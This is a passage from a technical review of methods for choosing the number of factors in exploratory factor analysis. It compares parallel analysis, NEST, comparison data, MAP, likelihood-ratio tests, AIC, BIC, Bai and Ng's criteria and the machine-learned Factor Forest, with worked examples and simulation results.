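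This is a problem if the data contain minor factors, weak but real sources of correlation such as similar wording in two questions. Random matrix theory gives a limit for detecting them. If all the other population eigenvalues are 1, a component does not stand out from noise unless its own population eigenvalue exceeds

1 + √(p/N)

For 30 variables, the limit is 1.55 with 100 people, 1.17 with 1,000 and 1.05 with 10,000. A component that is undetectable in one study can therefore easily exceed the limit in a larger one.

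Saccenti and Timmerman tested this with simulated data that had three minor factors for every major one. When the minor factors were very weak, parallel analysis counted the major factors almost perfectly in samples of 100 to 1,000 people. When the minor factors were somewhat stronger, it generally kept too many factors. Some methodologists had taken accurate counts like those in the first case as a sign that parallel analysis picks out major factors. Saccenti and Timmerman argue that the method doesn't distinguish major factors from minor ones and only lacks the power to detect the minor ones. An analyst who wants only the major factors can't rely on parallel analysis, especially with a large sample.

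### Simulating data that already contain k factors

In 2012 Samuel Green and colleagues proposed a revised parallel analysis that corrects the wrong comparison by simulating data with the factors already accepted. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* describes the steps. To test whether k factors are enough, the analyst fits a model with k factors to the real data and uses the model's loadings to simulate many data sets of the same size. If the real eigenvalue at position k + 1 exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the simulated eigenvalues at that position, k factors are too few, and the analyst repeats the test with k + 1.

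In the six-variable example, the best one-factor model gives every pair of variables a correlation of 0.44, the average of the actual correlations. Its population eigenvalues are one of 3.2 and five of 0.56. In samples of 500 people, chance would raise the largest of those five to at most about 0.56 × (1 + √(5/500))² = 0.68. The actual second eigenvalue of 0.8 is clearly higher, so the analyst adds a factor. A two-factor model reproduces the correlations exactly, and the third eigenvalue is similar to those in data simulated from that model, so the analyst stops at two factors.

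The result depends on how the analyst builds the model. Green and colleagues also tried simulating from principal components, but Achim rejects this method because components absorb unique variance. In the same example, two components plus independent noise give simulated data with a third eigenvalue of 0.33. The real data's third eigenvalue is 0.5, so with a large sample this version would add a third factor that does not exist. Requiring eigenvalues of at least 1, as Green and colleagues did, prevents this but also excludes the real second factor. However, *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* uses the component version, citing simulations in which the factor-model version performed very poorly. Achim simulated only from factor models, so his results do not compare the two versions.

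Ruscio and Roche published another approach, called comparison data, in 2012. Goretzko and Ruscio (2023) describe it in *The comparison data forest*. The analyst first creates a large artificial population with one factor, choosing the loadings to match the observed correlations as closely as possible and copying the distribution of each variable. The analyst then draws several hundred samples from this population and calculates the root mean square difference between each sample's eigenvalues and those of the real data. The analyst repeats this with two factors and uses a Mann-Whitney rank test to check whether the differences have become smaller. The analyst keeps adding factors until another one no longer improves the match.

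In the six-variable example, without sampling error, the root mean square difference is 0.11 with one factor and zero with two. The measure covers all the eigenvalues, so a weak factor among 60 variables would hardly change it. Ruscio and Roche used a lenient significance level of 0.30 to avoid missing such factors. Even so, the method kept too few factors in about 12 percent of Goretzko and Ruscio's simulated data sets, compared with 13 percent at the usual level of 0.05. Achim points out that stopping when the match no longer improves sacrifices completeness for simplicity, which is a drawback if the aim is to find every factor.

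Achim's own method, the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test (NEST), combines parts of the other two. It begins like parallel analysis, by testing the first eigenvalue against data with no factors. If that eigenvalue is too large, the analyst fits one factor and simulates 500 data sets from the model. The one-factor model fails if no more than 25 of them have a second eigenvalue as large as that of the real data. If it fails, the analyst fits two factors and tests the third eigenvalue, and so on until a model passes.

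| Method | Factors in the simulated data | What the analyst compares | Shared variances in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | None | Each eigenvalue in turn | None |
| Revised parallel analysis | k | Eigenvalue k + 1, reduced matrix | Estimated once |
| Comparison data | k, then k + 1 | All eigenvalues, full matrix | Refined repeatedly |
| NEST | k | Eigenvalue k + 1, full matrix | Refined repeatedly |

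Refining the shared variances affects the error rate. In the six-variable example, revised parallel analysis would use the first guess of the shared variance, 0.37, without refining it, and its one-factor model would give correlations of 0.43 instead of 0.44. The simulated data would contain slightly too little shared variance, which makes the real data look as if they needed another factor. In Achim's simulations, at a nominal error rate of 5 percent, revised parallel analysis rejected the correct number of factors 7.2 percent of the time and NEST did so 2.6 percent of the time.

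NEST corrects the comparison for the second and later factors but does not solve the problem of minor factors. If a minor factor exists, a model without it is false, and the test will reject that model if the sample is large enough. Achim accepts this and wants the test to find every dimension, including a factor that affects only two variables, so that the analyst can discard the unimportant ones knowingly.

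The better comparison also does not always change the answer. Brandenburg found NEST and parallel analysis about equally accurate in several simulations, including some in which each variable depended on two factors. Caron describes a limitation of every method based on eigenvalues. Six variables have 15 correlations but only six eigenvalues, so many different correlation matrices have the same eigenvalues. Most of these matrices have no meaningful factors, but the methods would still return a number of factors for them.

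### When permutation works in theory

For decades parallel analysis performed well in simulations but had almost no theory behind it. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, provided a theory for the permutation version. He treats the data as the sum of a signal, which comes from the factors, and noise. Shuffling each column leaves the noise statistically unchanged, since its columns were already unrelated, but scatters the signal from a few directions over many. If the scattered signal is small enough to ignore, the largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data is about the same as that of the noise alone. Dobriban proved that under certain conditions parallel analysis then keeps every factor clearly above the noise and none clearly below it.

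The main conditions are that there are many variables and that each factor affects more than a few of them. The second condition is easy to meet, since in a simulation with 300 variables and 500 people it was enough for a factor to affect six variables. The first condition matters more for questionnaires. Shuffling preserves the total variance of each variable, including the part that comes from the factors, so it overstates the noise. In the six-variable example, the unique variance is 0.5, but the shuffled variables have a variance of 1. Dobriban's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the factors' share of the total variance approaches zero as the data grow. That may suit genetic data, but in a typical psychological test the factors account for a large share.

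A strong factor therefore makes a weaker one harder to find, an effect that Dobriban calls shadowing. He measures a factor's strength by the square root of its summed squared loadings. As a rough guide, parallel analysis misses a factor if its share of the combined strength of all the factors is below

1/√N + 1/√p

Measuring more people reduces only the first term, so a large sample does not remove the effect when there are few variables. With 500 people and 300 variables, the limit is about 0.10. Dobriban simulated data of that size with two factors, holding one at a strength of 6 and raising the strength of the other. Parallel analysis found both factors until the stronger one reached about 25. It consistently found only one once the stronger factor passed 35, the point at which the weaker factor had about 15 percent of the combined strength.

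Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, replaced the shuffling with a calculated threshold, the theoretical upper limit for noise given the variances of the variables. This is faster and gives the same answer every time, but it does not prevent shadowing. They therefore added deflation, which subtracts each accepted factor from the data and recalculates the threshold from what remains. This resembles the falling reference values of the empirical Kaiser criterion. In their simulations, deflation recovered the hidden factors, though the number of factors it selected varied more from sample to sample. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that strong signals still affect the deflated method.

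Deflation can also keep too many factors, because each subtraction lowers the threshold and may let in another factor. Dobriban and Owen applied four methods to 9,730 genetic markers from 1,043 people in 51 populations. Permutation kept 212 factors and the calculated threshold kept 122. Deflation kept 1,042, stopping only when nothing was left to subtract. A stricter version of deflation, which keeps a factor only if the data are sufficient to estimate its direction accurately, kept four, although plots showed clear clusters of people in at least the first eight. Dobriban and Owen find it plausible that the genome contains a very large number of factors, but think the data can't provide good estimates of as many as 122.

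## Significance tests, partial correlations and information criteria

Rules based on eigenvalues ignore part of the information in the correlations. An analyst can instead fit a model with m factors and measure how far its implied correlations are from the observed ones. Adding a factor never makes the fit worse, so the analyst needs a way to decide when an improvement is too small to matter.

### The likelihood-ratio test

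Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the loadings and unique variances that make the data most probable, assuming normal distributions. This amounts to minimizing the misfit

F = ln|Σ̂| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ̂⁻¹) − p

where S is the observed covariance matrix, Σ̂ is the one the model implies, bars denote determinants and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. F is zero if the model reproduces S exactly and positive otherwise.

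He, Wang and Xu (2020), in *A Note on the Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Exploratory Factor Analysis*, describe the usual procedure. The analyst starts with m = 0 and calculates (N − 1)F. If the model is exactly true and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with

((p − m)² − (p + m))/2

degrees of freedom. If it exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution, the analyst rejects the model and tries m + 1 factors, stopping at the first model that passes. The degrees of freedom are the p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances minus the model's free parameters. For six variables, they come to 9 with one factor, 4 with two and 0 with three.

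In the earlier example of six variables in two groups, with correlations of 0.5 within groups and 0.4 between them, Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis on the full matrix miss the second factor at any sample size, but the likelihood-ratio test detects it. The best one-factor model gives every pair a correlation of 0.44, and its misfit in the population is 0.097. Chance adds about 9 to the test statistic on average, one for each degree of freedom, so with 100 people the statistic averages about 9 + 99 × 0.097 = 18.6. The 5 percent cutoff is 16.9, so the test rejects the one-factor model slightly more often than not. With 500 people the average is about 57, and rejection is almost certain.

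The same arithmetic explains why the test rejects every small model when the sample is large enough. If the population misfit is above zero, the statistic grows in proportion to N while the cutoff stays fixed. Suppose the correlation between groups is 0.46 instead of 0.4, so that the two factors correlate at 0.92. A single factor now gives every pair a correlation of 0.476, which is off by at most 0.024. The misfit is only 0.019, but the statistic averages about 11 with 100 people, 28 with 1,000 and 202 with 10,000. In real data, minor factors and other departures from the model have the same effect, and Preacher and colleagues call exact fit an untenable hypothesis.

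One remedy is to test for approximate fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the square root of the population misfit per degree of freedom, and analysts often treat a value below 0.05 as close fit. The one-factor model has an RMSEA of 0.10 when the groups correlate at 0.4 and 0.046 when they correlate at 0.46. Ignoring sampling error, an analyst using this cutoff would keep the second factor when the correlation is 0.4 and drop it when the correlation is 0.46. The decision no longer depends mainly on the sample size, but it does depend on the 0.05 cutoff, which is an informal guideline.

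The test also relies on a chi-square approximation that fails when there are many variables. Yinqiu He and colleagues simulated unrelated variables for 1,000 people. The statistic followed its expected distribution with 20 variables but not with 100. Multiplying it by Bartlett's correction, 1 − (2p + 4m + 5)/(6(N − 1)) for p variables, m factors and N people, made it accurate at 100 variables but not at 300. They proved that, for the test of no factors, the uncorrected approximation holds only if p is small relative to √N, and the corrected one only if p is small relative to N^(2/3). For 1,000 people, √N is about 32 and N^(2/3) is 100. When p is too large, the test rejects true models too often, which leads to too many factors.

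A direct test of m factors against m + 1 uses the drop in the statistic from one model to the next. Chen, Moustaki and Zhang (2020) show in *A Note on Likelihood Ratio Tests for Models with Latent Variables* that this drop does not follow the usual chi-square distribution. They simulated 5,000 data sets from a one-factor model, each with six variables and 5,000 people. A test of one factor against two, at a nominal level of 5 percent, rejected the true model 10.8 percent of the time. The test against an unrestricted covariance matrix behaved as expected.

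The reason is that the data can't determine the parameters of a factor that does not exist. Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, give a simple case in which a superfluous factor loads on a single variable and takes over some of that variable's unique variance. The loading can then take a range of values without changing the variances or covariances of the observed variables. The standard theory of the test assumes that no parameter can vary in this way.

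### Velicer's minimum average partial

Velicer (1976), in *Determining the Number of Components from the Matrix of Partial Correlations*, objected that significance tests keep components of no practical importance, especially in large samples. He wanted to keep only components that several variables share. His method uses partial correlations, which are the correlations that remain between variables after the analyst has removed whatever the components predict. For variables i and j and one component y, the partial correlation is

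(rᵢⱼ − rᵢᵧrⱼᵧ)/√((1 − rᵢᵧ²)(1 − rⱼᵧ²))

The analyst removes the first principal component, squares the partial correlations between all pairs of variables, and takes the average. The analyst then repeats this with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on up to p − 1, and keeps the number of components that gives the lowest average. If removing the first component raises the average, the analyst keeps none.

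The average falls at first because removing a widely shared component makes the numerators smaller. A later component may consist mostly of one variable. Removing it takes away much of that variable's variance, which shrinks the denominators but hardly changes the numerators, so the partial correlations grow. The table shows the averages for the six-variable example, where b is the correlation between groups.

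| Components removed | Average squared partial correlation, b = 0.2 | Average squared partial correlation, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A third component would raise both averages. The method therefore narrowly keeps two components when b = 0.2 and keeps one when b = 0.4. When b = 0.4, it would need at least seven variables in each group to find both factors, while Kaiser's rule needs only six.

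The method misses such factors because a component includes some of the unique variance of each variable. Removing the component therefore subtracts too much and leaves negative partial correlations. In the simplest case, a single factor lies behind k variables that all correlate at r. Removing the first component then makes every partial correlation −1/(k − 1), whatever the value of r. The method keeps the factor only if the average falls, which requires r to exceed 1/(k − 1). With three variables, r must exceed 0.5, so the loadings must be above 0.71. The loadings must exceed 0.45 with six variables and 0.32 with 11. A factor with few variables or weak loadings fails this condition even without sampling error.

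Simulations fit this account. In *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors*, Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone (2013) simulated data with six factors, four variables per factor and 500 people. On average, the method kept 0.4 too few factors when all the variables had high shared variance, and 1.8 too few when shared variance ranged widely.

Using factors instead of components would not solve the problem. Velicer points out that with maximum likelihood factor analysis the average never rises, so the rule would keep p − 1 factors. The excess that components remove therefore makes the method stop, but also makes it miss small factors. He recommended the method only for analysts who use components as a substitute for factor analysis or a first step towards it. When he applied it to six published data sets, it generally suggested fewer factors than earlier analysts had kept.

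### AIC and BIC

Information criteria add a penalty for each free parameter to a measure of misfit. A model with m factors has pm loadings and p unique variances, less m(m − 1)/2 for the freedom to rotate, so the number of free parameters is

q = pm + p − m(m − 1)/2

The measure of misfit is the deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the maximized likelihood. The two most common criteria are Akaike's information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978:

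AIC = deviance + 2q

BIC = deviance + q ln N

The analyst calculates the criterion for each m and chooses the smallest value. BIC has the larger penalty whenever N is at least 8.

With 12 variables, a two-factor model has 24 + 12 − 1 = 35 parameters and a three-factor model has 36 + 12 − 3 = 45. The 10 extra parameters add 2 × 10 = 20 to the AIC penalty and, with 500 people, 10 × ln 500 ≈ 62 to the BIC penalty. If the third factor lowers the deviance by 40, AIC improves by 20 and BIC gets worse by 22, so AIC selects three factors and BIC selects two.

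A larger sample can remove this disagreement. If the third factor is real, the drop in deviance from adding it grows roughly in proportion to N, while the BIC penalty grows only with ln N. The next table scales the drop of 40 to other sample sizes, ignoring the part due to chance.

| People | Drop in deviance | Cost under AIC | Cost under BIC | AIC selects | BIC selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
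| 125 | 10 | 20 | 48 | 2 factors | 2 factors |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | 62 | 3 factors | 2 factors |
| 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 69 | 3 factors | 3 factors |

The penalties differ because the criteria have different purposes. AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data from the same source. The deviance on the original data is too low for this purpose because the parameters were fitted to those data. Akaike (1987), in *Factor Analysis and AIC*, explains the correction. Compared with using the true parameter values, fitting q parameters lowers the deviance on the original data by about q on average. It also raises the deviance on new data by about q, because the estimates contain errors, so the total correction is 2q. In the example, AIC implies that the three-factor model's deviance on a new sample of 500 people would be about 20 lower than the two-factor model's.

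BIC comes from calculating how probable each model is, given the data. This calculation averages the likelihood over all the values the parameters might take, rather than using only the best-fitting ones. A model with many parameters spreads its probability over more possible data sets, so its average is lower unless the extra parameters greatly improve the fit. The ratio of two such averages is the Bayes factor, and *Navigating the Statistical Minefield of Model Selection and Clustering in Neuroscience* describes BIC as an approximation to its logarithm. If the analyst considers both models equally likely before seeing the data, the Bayes factor gives the odds between them afterwards. A BIC difference of 22 corresponds to odds of about 60,000 to 1 in favour of two factors.

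Those odds can't be taken literally, because the approximation assumes that the data determine every parameter, which is not the case when a model has a superfluous factor. Nguyen and Hirose note that the correct Bayesian penalty for factor models depends on more than the number of parameters, and statisticians have developed modified versions of BIC for this reason.

BIC can still be a good way to choose m even if the odds are wrong. Nguyen and Hirose proved that, with a fixed number of variables and a growing sample, BIC eventually selects the smallest number of factors that gives the best possible approximation to the population covariances. Leaving out a factor that improves this approximation lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to N, which eventually exceeds BIC's penalty because the penalty grows only with ln N. Adding a superfluous factor raises the log-likelihood by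 at most a multiple of ln ln N, which grows more slowly than the penalty. The AIC penalty does not grow with N, so the proof does not cover AIC, and an analyst who uses it can expect some risk of a superfluous factor in samples of any size.

The proof's main condition is that all the best-approximating models imply the same covariances. This is true if one of the candidate models is correct, and in that case BIC finds the correct number of factors. If none of them is correct, the result may be less useful. When the data contain many minor factors, each additional factor improves the approximation, so the best candidate is the one with the largest m on the analyst's list, and BIC will select it once the sample is big enough. Preacher and colleagues simulated data with minor factors and found that BIC began to keep too many factors in samples of 3,000, though AIC did so earlier and more severely.

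Choosing a model by AIC can make sense even if none of the candidates is true, since one wrong model can predict better than another. (The exact penalty of 2 per parameter does come from an argument that treats the model as correct.) If reality is too complex for any of the models, a larger sample lets the analyst estimate more of that complexity, and the number of factors that predicts best goes up. For prediction, then, AIC's tendency to select more factors in larger samples is appropriate. It is a fault only if the analyst wants a fixed number of major factors, and Preacher and colleagues advise choosing between these goals before choosing a criterion. *Using Akaike's information theoretic criterion in mixed-effects modeling of pharmacokinetic data* cites a result by Yang that a single criterion may be unable both to find the true model and to minimize prediction error.

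Akaike illustrated the difference between his criterion and the significance test with a well-known set of 24 psychological tests. A four-factor model has a chi-square statistic of 246.36 with 186 degrees of freedom. If the model were exactly true, a value this large would occur about once in 500 samples, so the test rejects it, but the statistician Karl Jöreskog considered the fit reasonable. AIC supports his judgement, at least when the four-factor model is compared with an unrestricted covariance matrix. The unrestricted matrix lowers the deviance by 246.36, but its 186 extra parameters add a penalty of 372. Akaike presented this as a success for AIC, but he judged it against one expert's opinion, as Kaiser did in defending his own rule.

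Akaike also reported that models with too many factors often produce improper solutions, in which the estimated unique variance of some variable is zero. AIC assumes proper estimates, so the analyst may be unable to use it for the models its penalty is supposed to rule out. He therefore added a prior distribution for the loadings that keeps the unique variances away from zero.

### Criteria for large economic data sets

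Economists often have hundreds of series, such as stock returns or price indices, measured over hundreds of months. The classical theory assumes that p is fixed while N grows, which is unrealistic for such data. *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* (Bai and Ng, 2002) reports that earlier researchers had found that the likelihood-ratio test gives more factors as the number of series increases, even if the true number stays the same.

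Bai and Ng's criteria use a penalty that depends on both dimensions. In the notation used so far, with p series and N months, the analyst extracts m principal components and calculates V(m), the average squared residual. One of the criteria is

IC(m) = ln V(m) + m × g, where g = (p + N)/(pN) × ln(pN/(p + N))

With 100 series and 60 months, g is 0.097, so another factor has to reduce the remaining variance by about 9 percent. With 1,000 series and 1,000 months, a reduction of 1.2 percent is enough.

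Bai and Ng proved that a criterion of this kind finds the true number of factors as p and N both grow, provided that the penalty g approaches zero but g multiplied by the smaller of p and N grows without limit. Omitting a real factor increases the residual variance by an amount that does not approach zero, so a penalty that does will not exclude the factor. Including a superfluous factor reduces the variance by an amount that shrinks like 1/p or 1/N, whichever is larger, and the penalty must shrink more slowly than that. AIC's penalty of 2/N shrinks too quickly. In simulations with one true factor, 100 series and 60 months, AIC in this form chose eight factors, the maximum allowed, while Bai and Ng's criterion chose one. With only ten series, however, their criterion also chose eight, so it is unsuitable for a short questionnaire.

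The proof also allows the unique parts of the series to be weakly correlated with one another, whereas the common factor model assumes they are uncorrelated. But the proof requires strong factors, meaning that the sum of each factor's squared loadings must grow in proportion to p. Each factor therefore has to affect a substantial share of the series, however many the economist adds. This requirement distinguishes a factor from a local correlation among a few series.

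The condition matters because real factors may not satisfy it. Suppose that ten variables load at 0.7 on one factor and the other variables are unrelated. The factor's eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.49 = 5.41. With 50 variables and 500 observations, including the factor lowers ln V by 0.115 and raises the penalty by 0.084, so the criterion keeps it. With 200 variables, the same factor lowers ln V by only 0.027 and raises the penalty by 0.035, so the criterion drops it. Parallel analysis would still find the factor easily, since the largest eigenvalue of 200 unrelated variables would be only about 2.7.

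*Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory* (2026) proves a similar result for certain economic series whose shocks fade slowly. After the economist transforms the series to make them stable, the contribution of one real factor shrinks like 1/p. The penalty shrinks more slowly, so the probability that the criterion misses this factor approaches 1 as the data grow.

*Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (2021) relaxes the condition by letting the sum of squared loadings grow like p raised to a power α, where α = 1 is the original assumption. Bai and Ng's criteria remain useful for counting all factors with α above zero, while a different criterion counts only those with α above one half. An economist with a single data set has only one value of p, so they can't observe a rate of growth and have to decide which factors are too weak to count.

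## Which rules err in which direction, and what the errors do to the factors

An analyst with real data can't check the number of factors against the truth, so methodologists test retention rules on simulated data. They choose a number of factors and a set of loadings, draw samples from that model, and record how often each rule returns the correct number. The results depend heavily on which models they choose, and most of these models are much tidier than real data.

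### Simulations with a known number of factors

William Zwick and Wayne Velicer published the best-known comparison in 1986. According to Pearson and colleagues, Zwick and Velicer drew 480 sample matrices from 48 population correlation matrices that differed in the number of factors, the number of variables and the size of the loadings. Parallel analysis consistently did better than Kaiser's rule, the scree plot, a version of the likelihood-ratio test, and Velicer's minimum average partial method (MAP). Zwick and Velicer had found in 1982 that the scree plot worked well, but that comparison did not include parallel analysis.

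Pearson and colleagues ran two much larger simulations. The first used 216,000 samples, each of size 200 or 500, with one to six factors and 4 to 12 variables per factor. Parallel analysis on the reduced correlation matrix gave the correct number of factors 94 percent of the time. BIC and the likelihood-ratio test were correct 93 percent of the time, MAP 91 percent, AIC 85 percent, parallel analysis on the full matrix 81 percent and Kaiser's rule 79 percent.

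In the second simulation, each variable loaded on only one factor, and the factors correlated at 0.4 in half of the conditions. The accuracy of parallel analysis rose to 99 percent with the reduced matrix and 96 percent with the full one. Kaiser's rule, which had been almost as accurate as parallel analysis on the full matrix in the first simulation, fell to 44 percent. Parallel analysis probably did worse in the first simulation because many variables loaded strongly on two factors, which shrinks the later eigenvalues and causes the method to miss factors. Such percentages are averages over the conditions a researcher chose, and Pearson and colleagues warn against reading them as general properties of a rule.

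The direction of the errors changed less. Parallel analysis on the full matrix almost never kept too many factors in either simulation. Kaiser's rule usually kept too many, and the excess grew with the number of variables. With six factors, 72 variables, 200 people and low shared variance, it kept an average of 13 factors in the first simulation and 21 in the second. With 500 people, the averages were still about 9 and 17. *Determining the Number of Principal Components* (Eaton, 1991) found that the rule kept too many components in every combination of conditions tested.

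Kaiser's rule can also keep too few factors. In the first simulation by Pearson and colleagues, it missed 0.7 factors on average when there were six factors with four variables each and 500 people. The direction of the error also depends on which matrix is used. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* reports a simulation with four factors and 200 people, in which the rule kept too many factors with principal components and tended to keep too few with factor methods, which use smaller eigenvalues.

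MAP and BIC usually keep too few factors, and they did worst when there were many correlated factors with few variables each. Pearson and colleagues simulated six factors that correlated at 0.4, each with four variables and mostly modest loadings. In samples of 500, MAP kept an average of 1.3 factors and BIC kept 3.6. Parallel analysis on the full matrix kept 5.4, the likelihood-ratio test 5.8 and AIC 6.1, while parallel analysis on the reduced matrix was almost exactly right.

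AIC and the likelihood-ratio test sometimes keep one factor too many, even on easy data. At a significance level of 5 percent, the test added an unnecessary factor about 5 percent of the time in nearly every condition, including those in which most other rules made no errors. AIC kept one factor too many in 10 to 20 percent of samples in most conditions, but it was seldom wrong by more than one.

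Caron tested NEST, which simulates data with the factors already accepted, on 24 variables with one to eight factors. He varied the loadings from 0.4 to 0.8, the correlations between factors from 0 to 0.3 and the sample size from 120 to 480. With one or two factors, NEST, parallel analysis and the empirical Kaiser criterion nearly always found the right number of factors. The likelihood-ratio test and the Hull method, which looks for an elbow in a plot of model fit against degrees of freedom, were right only about 80 percent of the time. With six or eight factors, NEST did best overall, followed by parallel analysis, though neither was reliable with low loadings and small samples.

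In the hardest condition, 24 variables load at 0.4 on eight factors that correlate at 0.3, so the first population eigenvalue is 2.33 and the next seven are only 1.18. In a sample of 120 people, 24 unrelated variables would produce eigenvalues up to about 2.1. Parallel analysis did better than NEST here, partly because Caron used the average of the random eigenvalues for parallel analysis and the stricter 95th percentile for NEST. He also gave all the factors in a data set equal strength, so his results provide little evidence about how well the rules find a weak factor beside a strong one.

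The empirical Kaiser criterion and the Hull method did worst in these hard conditions. *Descriptions of the Tests for the Number of Factors* reports that in Braeken and van Assen's own simulations, their empirical Kaiser criterion clearly outperformed parallel analysis when factors were correlated and had few variables each. Both results are plausible because the criterion can find correlated factors with eigenvalues somewhat above 1 but not those with eigenvalues below 1.

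Max Auerswald and Morten Moshagen compared several rules in 2019 and found that none was best in all conditions. They suggested combining parallel analysis with a newer method, such as comparison data or the empirical Kaiser criterion. *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis?* (2025) reviews the simulation literature, advises on when to use each rule, and urges more care with simple rules of thumb. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) presents a new method that chooses the number of factors that best predicts data left out of the fitting, and reports slightly better results than parallel analysis. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026) compares 15 methods on large models, where the choice is especially difficult.

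The table combines these findings with those from the preceding sections.

| Rule | Usual direction of error | Conditions that make it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Too many | Many variables, low shared variance, small samples; can keep too few when factors are correlated |
| Scree plot, read by eye | Too many, seldom by more than two | Low loadings and correlated factors, which blur the elbow |
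| Empirical Kaiser criterion | Too few | Many factors with eigenvalues near or below 1 |
| Parallel analysis, full matrix | Too few | Correlated factors, few variables per factor, small samples |
| Parallel analysis, reduced matrix | Little bias if the model is exact | Minor factors in large samples (too many); many correlated factors in small samples (too few) |
| NEST | Too few | Low loadings, small samples; minor factors in large samples (too many) |
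| Comparison data | Too few | Weak factors; questions with few answer categories |
| MAP | Too few | Few variables per factor, low loadings, correlated factors |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Slightly too many | Minor factors in large samples; very many variables |
| AIC | Too many, usually by one | Minor factors, increasingly so in larger samples |
| BIC | Too few | Small samples, low loadings, correlated factors; minor factors in very large samples (too many) |
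| Hull method | Too few | Many factors, low loadings |

### A rule learned from simulated data

Different rules may work best under different conditions, so David Goretzko and Markus Bühner introduced a method in 2020, the Factor Forest, that uses machine learning to combine them. They simulated many data sets with one to eight factors, 4 to 80 variables and 200 to 1,000 people. For each data set they calculated 184 numbers, including the eigenvalues, several measures of the size of the correlations, and the answers given by parallel analysis, comparison data and the empirical Kaiser criterion. They then trained a series of decision trees to predict the true number of factors from these numbers, with each tree correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. To use the method, an analyst calculates the same 184 numbers for the real data and enters them into the trained model.

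Goretzko and Bühner (2022), in *Factor Retention Using Machine Learning With Ordinal Data*, tested the Factor Forest on 760,000 simulated data sets that resembled questionnaires, with two to six possible answers to each question. It chose the correct number of factors 85.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for parallel analysis, 66.2 for comparison data, 64.7 for the empirical Kaiser criterion and 52.5 for Kaiser's rule. It showed almost no bias toward too many or too few factors when answers were spread symmetrically over the categories. Its accuracy was lower on yes-or-no questions, at 80 percent.

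The Factor Forest's largest advantage came with weak factors. In about 11 percent of the data sets, the number of population eigenvalues above 1 differed from the true number of factors. The Factor Forest was right in roughly 60 percent of these difficult cases and parallel analysis in roughly a quarter. The empirical Kaiser criterion was almost never right, as one would expect, because it keeps only factors whose sample eigenvalues exceed a threshold of at least 1. These accuracies are calculated from those Goretzko and Bühner report for all the data sets and for the other 89 percent.

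The Factor Forest depends on the simulated data it was trained on. Its training data included no cases with nine factors, so it has no basis for recommending nine. It was also trained to return whatever number its designers had put into the simulation. Their published test does not cover minor factors, for which they give only preliminary results in an online supplement. Goretzko's doctoral thesis does offer some evidence from real data, where the method's answers replicated more often than those of other rules.

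### When the factor model is only approximately true

Most simulations generate data from a factor model that holds exactly. Bollmann, Heene and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when it doesn't, in *What can the Real World do for simulation studies?* They fitted a five-factor model to the 30 scales of the German NEO-PI-R, a personality questionnaire that measures five broad traits with six scales each, using answers from 11,724 people. They simulated samples of 100 to 1,000 people from this model, then repeated the simulation after adding back the correlations that the five factors had left unexplained, which ranged from −0.10 to 0.15.

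With the exact model, AIC and MAP found five factors in 99 percent of samples, and BIC did in 83 percent. With the small extra correlations, AIC fell to 14 percent, BIC to 44 and MAP to 91. Parallel analysis hardly changed, going from 96 to 93 percent with the reduced matrix and staying at 92 with the full one.

AIC's extra factors are errors only if five is the right number. Correlations as large as 0.15 in a sample of 11,724 people are far too big to be due to chance, so the extra factors reflected real structure that the five-factor model leaves out. AIC captured more of this structure as the sample grew, choosing an average of 5.4 factors in samples of 100 people from the actual questionnaire data and 11.3 in samples of 1,000.

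When Bollmann and colleagues applied the rules to all 11,724 people, MAP and parallel analysis on the full matrix kept five factors, parallel analysis on the reduced matrix kept six, BIC kept 22 and AIC kept 29. The BIC and AIC counts shouldn't be taken literally, because the normal estimation of shared variances failed from 15 factors upwards. By the formula for degrees of freedom in the preceding section, a model of 30 variables with more than 22 factors has more unknowns than the data can determine, so BIC's count is at the limit and AIC's is above it.

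Bollmann and colleagues did the same with data from 1,352 people who took an intelligence test with nine subtests, three each for verbal, numerical and spatial ability. None of the five rules returned three factors. MAP kept one, parallel analysis on the full matrix kept two, and the other three rules kept four. The abilities correlated at 0.43 to 0.66, which explains why MAP and parallel analysis on the full matrix kept too few. In data simulated from an exact model with these correlations, parallel analysis on the full matrix found three factors in only 4 percent of samples. When Bollmann and colleagues set the correlations between the factors to zero, it found three in every sample.

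MAP found one factor in at least 99 percent of samples from the real intelligence data. It also found one factor in practically every sample from the simulated data, which had three. A rule can therefore give the same answer in almost every sample and still miss two thirds of the factors, so the Factor Forest's good replication rates don't by themselves show that it finds the right number.

### Twenty-one measurements of computer code

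In *Teaching Software Metrology*, Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) give a worked example in which the rules disagree even more. They took 21 measurements of about 1,000 classes, the units into which programmers divide Java code, from the program Apache Maven. They chose the measurements to reflect six properties: size, cohesion (how well the parts of a class belong together), coupling in two directions (how much a class uses others, and how much others use it) and inheritance in two directions.

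Parallel analysis kept 21 factors, as many as there were variables. Kaiser's rule kept five. The scree plot had bends at two, four and seven, and theory suggested six.

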